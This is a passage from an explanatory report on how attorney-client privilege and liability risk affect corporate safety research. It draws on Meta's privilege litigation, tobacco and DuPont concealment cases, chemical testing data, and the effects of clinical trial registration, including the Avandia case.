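The judges disagreed partly because they applied different law and considered different evidence. Kang noted that D.C. and the Ninth Circuit define the exception differently, and considered sworn statements from Meta employees, which Williams had refused to do. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that Williams declined to reconsider the D.C. ruling that January and said that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the documents.

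The District's highest court left the ruling in place on 16 July 2026. Meta had asked for a writ of mandamus, an emergency order to a lower court, which requires showing a much clearer mistake than an ordinary appeal does. The judges wrote that they could grant the writ only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud (MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026)). Meta therefore had to hand over the documents, but the court didn't endorse Williams's reasoning.

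The California approach protects existing studies from lawyers' interference better than it protects planned ones. If a lawyer waters down a report, plaintiffs can obtain the original and show a jury both versions. But if a lawyer persuades a company not to begin a study, no original exists, and the Los Angeles ruling expressly protects advice about future research. A firm could therefore avoid studying a harm on its lawyers' advice, and plaintiffs would see only that no study took place.

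In August 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took a different approach at the Oakland trial. The states wanted Jason Sattizahn, the former researcher on Meta's virtual reality headsets, to testify that lawyers had pushed for changes to his findings. Meta objected that the lawyers had been giving legal advice. The Daily Journal reported that Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers she viewed an attorney's comments on ongoing research as unprotected business advice. Under this approach, the comments were never privileged, so nobody needs the crime-fraud exception or has to prove misconduct.

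The judge left Meta some protection. She said she would consider each communication separately, and ruled that one exhibit was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion. Even where a lawyer's instruction was privileged, the researcher could describe what the report had contained before the change. Her remarks about ongoing research came during a hearing, in a trial that soon ended in a settlement, so other judges may not follow them. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media.

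Other plaintiffs have continued to challenge Meta's privilege claims. In September, a federal judge in California ordered Meta to review its claims over 300 documents again, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited as evidence Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The hats may have been a joke, but they suggest that employees often heard the phrase.

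### The case for protecting lawyers' advice

In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court wanted employees to speak frankly with their company's lawyers. That frankness depends on predictable protection, because employees must decide how much to say long before a judge rules on the privilege. The Court warned that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, made this argument against the D.C. ruling in a joint brief. They feared that a rule against "obfuscating" liability would cover most of what company lawyers do, because nearly all advice about legal risk makes a company's liability harder to prove. They also objected to a second reason Williams gave in January, that the documents were direct evidence of consumer fraud. If relevance to an alleged fraud is enough to overcome the privilege, plaintiffs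 can attack it simply by alleging fraud.

Some of the legal advice that firms want to keep privileged would improve research. For example, a lawyer might ask an engineer who wrote "this is negligence" in a test report to describe the fault instead. The Chamber of Commerce warns that if employees can't get such advice in confidence, they may avoid lawyers or censor themselves.

This is a good argument against a vague exception, but it doesn't fit Documents 1 and 2 very well. By Williams's description, the lawyers wanted material removed because government investigators could use it. One way to tell the two kinds of advice apart is to ask whether the lawyer would want the change if nobody were investigating the company. Correcting a careless legal conclusion would still make sense, but removing a finding about teenagers' vulnerability would not.

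*Upjohn* is also an imperfect guide to safety research. The company's employees already knew the facts, and the tax authorities could still get those facts from them, whereas an experiment produces facts that nobody knew before. If only a lawyer and a consultant see the result, plaintiffs may have no practical way to learn it without repeating the experiment, and they may lack the data to do so. Privilege can therefore hide much more when it covers research than when it covers interviews.

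### More studies, or studies that nobody can use?

Privilege could still be worthwhile despite that drawback if it persuaded firms to study harms they would otherwise ignore. For example, suppose a battery study would cost the scooter company $1 million and have a 25% chance of finding a serious defect. Fixing the defect would save the company $20 million in later claims. But if people who had already been burned obtained the study, the company would have to pay them an extra $30 million.

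If the plaintiffs are certain to obtain the study, the company expects to lose $3.5 million by doing it, because a bad result costs $10 million more than it saves and the study costs $1 million. If the study is certain to stay secret, the company expects to gain $4 million. In this example, privilege makes the company willing to do a study it would otherwise avoid, as defenders of privilege hope. Even uncertain protection is enough, as long as the chance that a court orders the study's release is below about 53%.

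Now suppose the lawyers keep the study secret by showing it to so few engineers that the company fixes a defect only one time in ten. The expected saving falls to $500,000, less than the cost of the study, so the company gains nothing from it except perhaps some help with its legal defence. The extent to which privilege encourages useful research therefore depends on whether the people who can fix the product are allowed to read the results.

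The interviews suggest that this condition often fails, at least after cyberattacks. Lawyers limited who saw the conclusions and discouraged investigators from writing recommendations, and both make repairs less likely. Something similar happened at Instagram, where lawyers filtered the teen-safety data that reached Adam Mosseri. Such filtering lets an executive truthfully say he didn't know about a finding, but it also keeps him from acting on it. According to Law360's *'News To Me'*, the lawyers filtered the data to reduce Mosseri's "litigation exposure risk", and he told the court that this was news to him.

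There is much less evidence that privilege leads to more research. The Supreme Court offered no data in *Upjohn*, and the Chamber of Commerce named no study that a company had cancelled because it doubted the privilege. Privilege may still encourage research, and this is most plausible for research that a company could easily put off. The cybersecurity interviews don't cover research of that kind.

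Researchers may struggle to measure the effect by checking whether companies study more harms where judges define the privilege broadly. A national company can face lawsuits in many places over the same product, and it can't know which judge will eventually rule on a document. The Chamber of Commerce makes much the same point when it argues that companies everywhere must take the D.C. ruling into account. If so, one strict court could affect companies' research across the country, leaving no unaffected firms for comparison.

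So far, there is clearer evidence that privilege changes how firms conduct and record research than that it increases the amount they do. Privilege is useful to a company that wants to prepare for a lawsuit or have lawyers control an awkward subject, as tobacco companies did for decades. It is much less useful to a company that wants to fix its product, because sharing a study with more engineers gives a judge more reason to think its purpose was business rather than legal.

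Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose to separate confidentiality from legal advice. Material from an investigation would be confidential whether or not a lawyer had commissioned it, so the company could let its own engineers work with the investigators and keep a full report. In return, a hacked company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis, so that outsiders could hold it responsible for poor security. Some laws already protect certain kinds of self-testing without requiring a lawyer. The proposal would also leave lawyers with less to do. Schwarcz and colleagues mention a "more cynical" explanation for the current system, which is that the emphasis on confidentiality helps lawyers keep control of the work.

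## How did tobacco and chemical companies respond to the threat of exposure?

Two large collections of documents show how American cigarette companies handled research that plaintiffs might use against them. In 1994 an anonymous source sent a university researcher thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson, a US subsidiary of British American Tobacco (BAT). *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of articles in the medical journal *JAMA* based on those pages, documents from Congress and a former BAT officer's papers. The other collection comes from the federal government's 1999 suit against the main manufacturers. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling, and the Supreme Court declined to hear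 the case in 2010 (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*).

Whoever leaked the Brown & Williamson papers presumably chose damaging ones, so the papers are a poor guide to how often the company's lawyers interfered. The court record is less skewed because the companies could call their own witnesses and produce documents that helped them.

### Closed laboratories

R.J. Reynolds had a biology laboratory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, known as the Mouse House. Its scientists exposed rabbits to cigarette smoke and saw lung damage that resembled early emphysema. In March 1970 the company closed the laboratory and dismissed all 26 researchers. One of them, Joseph Bumgarner, later said that company lawyers had collected the scientists' notebooks.

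Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for the closure, but the best evidence for it concerns the company's files rather than the closure itself. In December 1969 Murray Senkus, the research director, wrote to a company lawyer about "invalidating" some research reports. He offered to remove reports once it became clear that defending lawsuits required it, or to have the authors rewrite the objectionable parts. The closure came three months later, but the link between the two is an inference.

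Competition may also have discouraged this research. In a 1968 memo, Helmut Wakeham, head of research at Philip Morris, mentioned a "gentleman's agreement" among the companies not to do biological studies in their own laboratories, and suspected that some were ignoring it. Kessler found that such an agreement existed. Besides protecting the companies' position in court, it would have protected their sales, because no manufacturer could then use its own animal tests to advertise a safer cigarette.

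Philip Morris closed a nicotine laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, in April 1984, eight months after Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, sued it and two other manufacturers. The company had hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, in 1980 to look for a substance that would act on the brain as nicotine does but strain the heart less. DeNoble and a colleague, Paul Mele, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a common sign that a drug may be addictive. A scientific journal accepted their paper in 1983, but Philip Morris made them withdraw it.

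DeNoble told Congress in 1994 that executives had worried about the effect of the findings in court. The written record partly confirms this. A lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, which defended cigarette companies, reviewed the nicotine work and called such research "ill-advised from a litigation point of view". Linking that advice to the closure still requires an inference, though a small one. Philip Morris also had reason to fear regulation, since proof that nicotine was addictive would strengthen the case for regulating cigarettes as drugs.

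### Research abroad, and research for lawyers

Philip Morris continued animal research. In April 1970, a few weeks after Reynolds closed its laboratory, Wakeham recommended buying INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne that already worked for Philip Morris. He wrote that the company could use it to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Philip Morris bought the laboratory through a Swiss subsidiary.

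Wakeham doesn't explain the reluctance in that sentence, but later papers suggest that the company was worried about leaving written records. In 1977 Robert Seligman, another research executive, wrote that Philip Morris had gone to "great pains to eliminate any written contact" with INBIFO. Handwritten notes by Thomas Osdene, who directed research in Richmond, include instructions to ship documents to Cologne and to destroy certain messages. The aim was presumably to keep such papers from American plaintiffs, though Osdene doesn't mention them in the notes.

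INBIFO studied cigarette smoke, including secondhand smoke, for decades. The threat of exposure therefore didn't stop this research, but it did lead the company to keep the results where American courts and most of its own scientists were unlikely to see them.

The industry also paid for outside research through the Council for Tobacco Research, which said that independent scientists chose the grants. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* describes a separate group of "special projects" that company lawyers handled outside the usual process. According to Taylor's *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform*, a Committee of Counsel, made up of the companies' top lawyers, took over the search for seemingly independent scientists who would do research and testify from 1964. One of the *JAMA* papers, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), concluded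 that scientific merit played little part in the lawyers' choice of projects.

The companies' own papers give a legal motive for the special projects. In notes from a 1981 meeting of the companies' lawyers, someone explains that certain work had gone through lawyers because the companies were afraid of discovery and "did not want it out in the open". Judge H. Lee Sarokin quoted the notes in a 1992 order against the industry's claims of privilege. An appeals court threw out the order and took Sarokin off the case for appearing biased, but that doesn't change what the notes contain.

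### What employees could write

In 1970 David Hardy of Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote to Brown & Williamson's general counsel about comments by company staff, some of which, Taylor reports, seemed to show that employees believed smoking caused disease. Hardy warned that such comments could prove the company's actual knowledge of the danger, which would help a smoker win compensation and might justify punitive damages. He explained unusually clearly how liability based on what a company knows can affect what it wants its scientists to say.

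Hanauer, Bero and colleagues (1995), in *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits*, examined how the company's lawyers acted on that fear. In 1985 one lawyer, J. Kendrick Wells, marked research documents as "deadwood" and suggested shipping them to BAT in England. He also suggested that nobody in the research department make notes or lists of what was removed, although an ordinary clear-out of old files would normally produce a list.

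Doing no research also carried some risk, because cigarette makers were obliged to study the safety of their products, as Guardino and Daynard point out. But the risk was small for a long time. Smokers and their families filed about 800 claims between 1954 and 1994 and won only two, and appeals courts overturned both verdicts.

### Lawsuits or sales?

Almost everything the cigarette companies did to protect themselves in court also protected their sales. A smoker who learned that Reynolds had damaged rabbits' lungs might sue or quit smoking. The legal and commercial motives are easier to separate where they conflict, as they did at Liggett, a smaller manufacturer.

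In the 1970s Liggett developed a cigarette called XA, whose additives greatly reduced tumours in mice painted with its tar. A safer cigarette might have sold well, but according to James Mold, a Liggett scientist, the company dropped XA because selling it would have amounted to admitting that its other cigarettes were dangerous. Mold testified in the Cipollone case that lawyers began attending every meeting about the project and collecting the notes. He was only one witness, and new cigarettes often fail for commercial reasons. If his account is right, legal risk stopped Liggett from selling a product it had already developed, which does more harm than leaving a study undone.

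### The duty to report chemical risks

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 doesn't cover tobacco. Congress included section 8(e), which requires companies to report known chemical risks, after complaints that manufacturers had been slow to reveal dangers. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

A firm that has done the tests can still avoid reporting by deciding that a bad result doesn't mean much. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), EPA complained that some companies found serious effects and then discounted them after weighing all the evidence. EPA wanted companies to report significant increases in animal tumours or birth defects at once, even if they believed that nobody was exposed to the chemical. Companies replied that EPA had changed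 its interpretation of the reporting requirement, and that its very high penalties discouraged them from checking their old files.

EPA denied changing anything but offered a deal. A company that signed up would search its files and pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. The law otherwise allowed fines of up to $25,000 for each day of delay, or about $9 million a year for a single study. In return, the company gave up its right to a hearing and accepted that each late study was a violation. EPA later let companies with large archives ask for more time and encouraged them to send in studies as they found them.

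The $1 million cap on payments favored the companies that had withheld the most studies. A company reached the cap after 67 human studies or 167 other studies, and any further studies added nothing to what it paid. The 123 companies that settled together turned over more than 10,000 studies, and several paid the full $1 million.

The programme is good evidence that lower penalties lead companies to disclose existing research, but it doesn't show whether they then did more research, because EPA had asked them only to look through their files.

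In 2019, EPA almost stopped putting section 8(e) reports online. It had posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but The Intercept (2021) found only one posted after that. Two EPA employees said companies kept submitting reports. Publicity therefore doesn't seem to determine whether companies obey the rule, though they may have expected EPA to publish the reports eventually, as it later did.

### DuPont and PFOA

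From 1951, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 the company studied pregnant workers and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA passes from mother to fetus. In the late 1980s it found PFOA in local tap water above its own safety guideline of one part per billion. It didn't report either finding to EPA. When the agency asked in 1997 for "known toxicological information" about PFOA as a condition of the plant's waste permit, DuPont sent some but left out the 1981 results.

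EPA learned of these results in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents through discovery while suing DuPont on behalf of local residents. DuPont had not reported them to EPA, even though a reporting duty had been in place for two decades. EPA brought its own case in 2004. During settlement talks, DuPont handed over 41 boxes of papers, in which officials found three more studies, all on rats, that the company should have reported.

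In theory, the penalty for the 1981 study alone could have reached $183.8 million, but EPA expected much less, according to its memo on the settlement. If a judge decided that the missing data had not directly disrupted EPA's work, the maximum would fall to about $6.1 million. If the judge counted only the last five years before the complaint, it would be about $16.6 million. EPA might have won no penalty over the tap water, because its own letters and notices about the 1991 audit programme had left companies unsure what they had to report. A judge who read the programme's documents admitted to "great difficulty making sense" of them.

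DuPont settled with EPA in December 2005. According to EPA's announcement, the company paid $10.25 million, then the largest administrative penalty in the agency's history, and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The largest, at $5 million, was research into whether nine DuPont products break down into PFOA. DuPont admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting rule differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

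The case is mainly about concealment, since DuPont kept testing the tap water after it got bad results. The settlement was also cheap for a company of DuPont's size, at less than $700,000 a year when spread over 1981 to 2005. The case may still have had some effect on other companies. EPA noticed a "significant increase" in reports from industry after it filed the complaint, but it gave no numbers, and companies may have been resubmitting old studies.

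### Wagner's case that ignorance pays

DuPont had findings to report, but for most chemicals in the early 1980s, no toxicity data were available. Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American liability law is partly to blame for this lack of data.

Someone who sues over a cancer that developed decades after exposure to a chemical must show, with scientific evidence, that the chemical can cause that cancer. Some of that evidence is impossible to get because the experiments can't ethically be run on people, but much of it is missing only because nobody has paid for ordinary laboratory tests. Courts hold both gaps against the plaintiff, although the manufacturer could fill the second much more easily. It is therefore very hard to sue over a chemical that nobody has studied, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

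A manufacturer that tests its products may give plaintiffs evidence they would otherwise lack. Some states protect a company whose research was as good as the science of the day allowed, but plaintiffs can often choose to sue in a state that doesn't. Even in states that do, a judge or jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short, which leaves the company unprotected against its own bad results. Good results bring little reward, because customers tend to assume that products are safe and competitors selling the same chemical benefit without paying for the tests.

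Wagner relies heavily on a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which estimated how much testing had been done on different kinds of chemical:

| Type of chemical | Approval required before sale in the US? | Share with no toxicity data |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and the ingredients mixed with them | Yes | 25% |
| Pesticides and their other ingredients | Yes | 38% |
| Food additives | Yes | 46% |
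| Cosmetic ingredients | No | 56% |
| Other chemicals in commerce | No | 76–82% |

The pattern suggests that a duty to test makes a large difference, and the EU's later rules on chemicals rest on the same idea. It is weaker evidence about the effect of lawsuits, since drug companies face plenty of them and test more than anyone. The US government could order tests of other chemicals but rarely did. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that EPA received test results on only 22 of them in the 15 years after the 1976 Act.

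Wagner also collected data on 43 chemicals. The number of patents mentioning a chemical had almost no correlation (0.09) with the number of long-term animal studies on it, so companies were finding new uses for chemicals without testing them more. The number of published court opinions about a chemical correlated very closely (0.94) with the number of epidemiological studies, which look for disease in exposed people. Wagner takes this as evidence that research attracts lawsuits.

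The second correlation has other possible explanations. A chemical that harms many people will attract both scientists and lawyers, and lawsuits can also attract scientists' interest, as happened with the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. Wagner also found no correlation between lawsuits and long-term animal studies, the kind a manufacturer would most likely run before anyone was hurt. Of the human studies whose authors Wagner could trace, 95% came from universities or research institutes. Companies may have paid for some of them, but the figures mostly show that plaintiffs sue when outsiders publish, not that companies suffer for doing their own tests.

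Wagner accepts that nobody can prove liability rules cause companies to stay ignorant, and gives several reasons why companies might skip safety tests even if they had no fear of lawsuits. Testing one chemical for cancer and birth defects cost $300,000 to $700,000 in 1982, and by 1996 a cancer study alone cost $2 million to $4 million. Managers can also expect to have changed jobs long before a slow disease appears.

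### Why firms test anyway

Companies often need test results to sell a product. A drug or pesticide can't go on the market without them, and the figures for cosmetic ingredients suggest that companies do some testing even where the law doesn't require approval. They have a commercial reason to test for a rash, because a cream that causes one will lose customers within days. That reason is much weaker for a cancer that takes 20 years to develop, because nobody is likely to connect it with the product.

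Companies also test to protect their workers, who usually have the highest exposure and whose illnesses a company doctor may notice first. DuPont studied pregnant workers after its supplier, 3M, warned it about birth defects in rats. It moved women out of the Teflon area in 1981 but said nothing to people living near the factory.

Research can also reduce a company's legal costs if it leads to an early recall. According to plaintiffs' lawyers, recalling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, would have cost its manufacturer about $50 million in 1974, while defending the device cost nearly $500 million. The manufacturer had done little testing, and a California court counted its decision not to test as evidence against it. As in *Borel*, ignorance was a poor defence once other evidence had linked the product to the injuries.

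Monsanto is a possible counterexample to Wagner's argument. Its chief executive said in 1981 that the company took the lead in testing and that regulators had no bearing on its need to test. Wagner is sceptical, because Monsanto later objected to EPA rules that would have required basic screening of several chemicals at $200,000 to $328,000 each. The objection suggests that Monsanto hadn't screened some chemicals, although objecting to the cost of a particular test is not the same as refusing to test.

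The 10,000 studies from EPA's audit programme are a bigger problem for Wagner's argument, since they show that companies knew more than the public record suggested. Wagner thought widespread secret testing was unlikely because companies had seen others punished when their research came out. EPA's experience suggests that many companies tested and kept quiet. However, the studies came from only 123 companies, and some chemicals probably accounted for several studies each, so tens of thousands of chemicals may still have gone untested.

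### Two kinds of legal risk

Cigarette makers and chemical companies faced different risks from their own research. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General declared that smoking causes lung cancer, outside scientists had produced most of the evidence of harm, so a cigarette company could no longer prevent that proof by closing a laboratory. It could still limit the evidence of what it knew, which was the subject of Hardy's letter. For an obscure industrial chemical, the manufacturer's test may be the only one, so skipping it can leave no proof that the chemical harms anyone.

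The evidence that legal risk drove decisions is stronger for tobacco than for chemicals. The tobacco papers include lawyers' warnings about the damage that research and careless comments would do in court, and the 1981 notes record fear of discovery as the reason for a particular arrangement. For chemicals, the case rests mostly on incentives, plus examples of companies, such as DuPont, that hid their findings. Wagner (2004) adds in *Commons Ignorance* that companies with a lot at stake also try to discredit public research, as cigarette makers did for decades. Doing so costs far more than staying silent, and few chemicals are profitable enough to justify the expense.

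Most untested chemicals probably went untested without any involvement from lawyers, because no customer asked for the data, no regulator required them, and the tests cost money. Expense may not be the whole explanation, since the National Research Council found that chemicals produced in large volumes had been tested no more often than others, although their makers could presumably better afford it. Fear of lawsuits would explain that pattern, but a simpler explanation is that testing did nothing for sales at any volume. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) wants courts to make companies investigate harms they have deliberately avoided learning about, as well as disclose what they know. Such an order would address either cause, because the company would have to do the study whether or not it was profitable.

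## When has forced disclosure led to more or better research?

The best evidence that forced disclosure can improve research comes from medicine. Regulators won't let a drug company sell a new drug without trials, so a rule that makes trial results public applies to research the company has to do anyway.

### Naming the outcome in advance

Researchers register a trial by entering it in a public database before they have any results. The entry describes the trial's design and names its primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment.

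Suppose a company tests a heart drug that does nothing, and records 20 unrelated measures of patients' health. By the usual statistical standard, each measure has a 1 in 20 chance of showing an effect by luck, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The company could write up the lucky measure as if it had been the point of the trial, but if the trial was registered, anyone can compare the paper with the original entry. Registration also makes it harder to hide a whole trial, because outsiders can see an entry with no results and ask what happened.

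Congress set up the US trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, through a 1997 law. In 2004 leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 law added a requirement to post results.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body, funded each one at more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

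Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick the main outcome afterwards, about half of these later trials could have reported success, and most of the drop would have disappeared.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. About 60% of both the earlier and later trials used a placebo, so the later ones didn't face tougher comparisons. More industry influence should have led to more good results, but there were fewer. However, ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Because registration began for every trial at once, the data can't separate its effect from anything else that changed around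 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that it caused the drop. Selective reporting probably explains some of it. Their comparison is about how honestly researchers report government-funded trials, so it can't show whether companies do more research when they have to register it.

### Avandia

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) began selling the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as Avandia in 1999. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it because it lowered blood sugar. The early trials were too small to show how it affected the heart, although heart and circulatory disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes.

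The data that raised the alarm about Avandia became public because of a lawsuit over another GSK drug, the antidepressant Paxil. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for allegedly withholding results from Paxil trials in children. Sixteen days later GSK announced a public register of its trials. The settlement that August, set out in the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, made the register mandatory. GSK admitted no wrongdoing, but it had to post a summary of every trial it had sponsored that ended after 27 December 2000, plus older ones likely to affect a doctor's judgement about drugs it was promoting. Its chief legal officer had to certify compliance every year for ten years. GSK also paid $2.5 million, and the first results it posted came from 65 Avandia trials, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical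 Trial Results Online Today*.

Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic searched GSK's register, FDA files and medical journals. In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (2007), they combined 42 trials, 35 of which they had found through the register. Of those 35, 26 had not been published in a journal. Patients on rosiglitazone had 43% higher odds of a heart attack, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Their odds of dying from heart or circulatory disease were 64% higher, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

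These figures rest on few heart attacks. There were 86 among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 others, so the crude rate was slightly lower on rosiglitazone (0.55% against 0.59%). The crude rates are misleading because the trials differed in length and in their patients, and in one of the largest, twice as many people took the comparison drugs as took rosiglitazone. Nissen and Wolski therefore compared patients only with others in the same trial. That is the right approach, but with so few heart attacks per trial, reclassifying a handful could change the result. They acknowledged this and asked GSK to give outside researchers its data on individual patients.

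In *Cardiovascular safety of rosiglitazone*, a letter to the *Lancet*, Krall (2007) wrote that GSK's own combined analyses in 2005 and 2006 had also suggested an increased heart risk, though he argued that the results depended heavily on the method. The FDA had received a GSK analysis in October 2005, but Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist, complained to Healio (2008) that nothing had happened until Nissen and Wolski published. Within months of their paper, an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased heart risk, and the FDA required a prominent warning on its label. GSK had done the research and told its regulator, but the label changed only after outsiders could analyse the trials themselves.

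Later evidence on rosiglitazone is mixed. RECORD, a trial of the drug's long-term effects on the heart that Europe's regulator had asked for in 2000, followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. According to the review *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, patients on rosiglitazone were no more likely to be hospitalized for heart or circulatory disease or to die of it, but there were too few heart attacks to judge that risk separately. Experts at Duke University re-examined the data at the FDA's request and confirmed the original findings.

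By 2020 researchers could use GSK's data on individual patients, as Nissen and Wolski had wanted. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used such data from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. *Look at Avandia Data Shows Stronger Link to Heart Problems* (Caffrey, 2020) reports that the combined risk of heart attack, heart failure and death was 33% higher on rosiglitazone. Heart failure was the clearest danger. The estimate for heart attacks shrank when the researchers added trials for which they had only summaries. Nissen and Wolski were probably right that the drug was bad for the heart, but the evidence is still weaker for heart attacks, the specific harm they reported, than for heart failure.

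### The heart trials that followed

In December 2008 the FDA asked the makers of all new type 2 diabetes drugs for evidence on heart risk. A review by the FDA (2018) shows that Avandia was one of several reasons. Another diabetes drug, muraglitazar, had been linked to deaths, heart attacks and strokes before it reached the market, and in a large trial, more patients died when doctors lowered their blood sugar aggressively.

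Before selling a drug, a company now had to show that the drug was very unlikely to increase the risk of heart trouble by 80% or more. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was not also below 1.3, the company might have to run a larger trial after approval. The request applied whether or not earlier trials had shown any sign of heart trouble. This removed one reason to avoid noticing early warnings, since doing so would no longer let a company avoid the heart study.

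The new trials were also better at detecting harm. In the late-stage trials that GSK's competitors used to win approval for saxagliptin, only 3% to 13% of patients had a history of coronary artery disease. The drug's later heart trial enrolled 16,492 people, nearly 80% of whom had established heart or circulatory disease. Any effect on the heart is much more likely to show up in such patients.

By 2018 companies had completed eight of these trials. None found an increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths taken together, and some found a decrease. In a trial of semaglutide with 3,297 patients, these events were significantly less common than with a placebo. A 2015 trial of another class of drugs, SGLT2 inhibitors, unexpectedly found that they helped with heart failure. According to AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk*, manufacturers responded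 by starting trials specifically on heart failure, and one of those also succeeded.

Companies began some of this research voluntarily after a required study revealed a new market. They could have run the first heart trials without a requirement, but before 2008 they tended to leave out the patients most at risk. The FDA still approved thirteen new non-insulin diabetes drugs in the decade after the requirement began, though nobody can count the drugs that companies dropped because the trials were too expensive. A critic could fairly say that the FDA made companies run very large trials to look for a danger that none of the eight drugs turned out to have. In 2020, the FDA replaced the 2008 guidance with a broader approach to safety (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*).

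### Who posts their results?

Many trial sponsors still don't post results as required. The FDA (2026) found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to be required to report and past their deadline. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some of those trials apparently had permission to report late or had results under review, according to Citeline's *The FDA and trial results*, so not every reminder indicated a violation.

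The duty doesn't cover some trials, including the earliest tests in humans. Jennifer Kao of UCLA found that only 30% of more than 147,000 mid- and late-stage trials had reported results within two years. Drug companies did so about 25% less often than public sponsors, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

Clearer disclosure rules seem to increase reporting. In 2017 the US government spelled out which trials' results had to be reported and widened the requirement. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, found that sponsors then reported 75% of unsuccessful mid-stage trials within two years, up from 60%. For successful trials the share rose less, from 85% to 92%. The rule had a larger effect on failures, which companies most want to hide.

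### Did companies run fewer trials?

In the model by Dahm, González and Porteiro, a compulsory results database reduces the number of trials because companies fear bad news about their own drugs. Hsu, Lee and colleagues found in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024) that companies did start fewer drug projects after the 2007 law, but mainly for another reason.

A study of the 2007 disclosure law compared diseases for which companies ran nearly all the trials with diseases for which universities ran many. University researchers had been registering trials since 2004 in order to publish in major journals, so the law should have released less new information about the diseases they studied. Where the companies' share of trials was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference), new projects fell by 6.5%. Companies also suspended existing projects about 4.9% more often, an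 increase of only about half a percentage point on a base of 11% a year.

Hsu and colleagues attribute most of this to companies learning from rivals' failures. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend a project after its rivals suspended theirs, presumably because it faced less competition. After the law, this pattern weakened or reversed, and companies with weaker records reacted most. Fear of publishing one's own bad results wouldn't produce that change, though it could have contributed to the overall effect. The 2007 law also gave the FDA new powers over drug safety, and the comparison accounts for them only if they affected both groups of diseases about equally.

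Fewer projects can be an improvement if the missing ones would have repeated a rival's mistake. Reports of serious harm to patients also fell in the diseases where the law released the most information. But some of the abandoned projects might have worked. Hsu and colleagues roughly estimate that the health lost through lower investment about equaled the health gained from safer drugs.

Companies may also wait for each other's results. Cunningham and colleagues found that after the 2017 rule, the typical mid-stage trial took about 900 days, up from 700. The share of first-stage trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. These figures only compare before and after the rule, so rising costs could be part of the explanation. But from 2017, companies were also less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not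 yet reported, as one would expect if they were waiting for the results.

A drug company that waits for a rival's results still has to run its own trial before it can sell its drug. That limits how far disclosure can reduce research in medicine.

### Europe's rule for chemicals

The European Union has applied a similar condition to chemicals since 2007. Under its REACH law, a company generally must register a chemical and submit safety data before it can make or import more than a tonne of it a year. The larger the quantity, the more data the company must supply. Makers of the same chemical can file jointly and share the cost, which deals with Wagner's point about competitors who benefit without paying.

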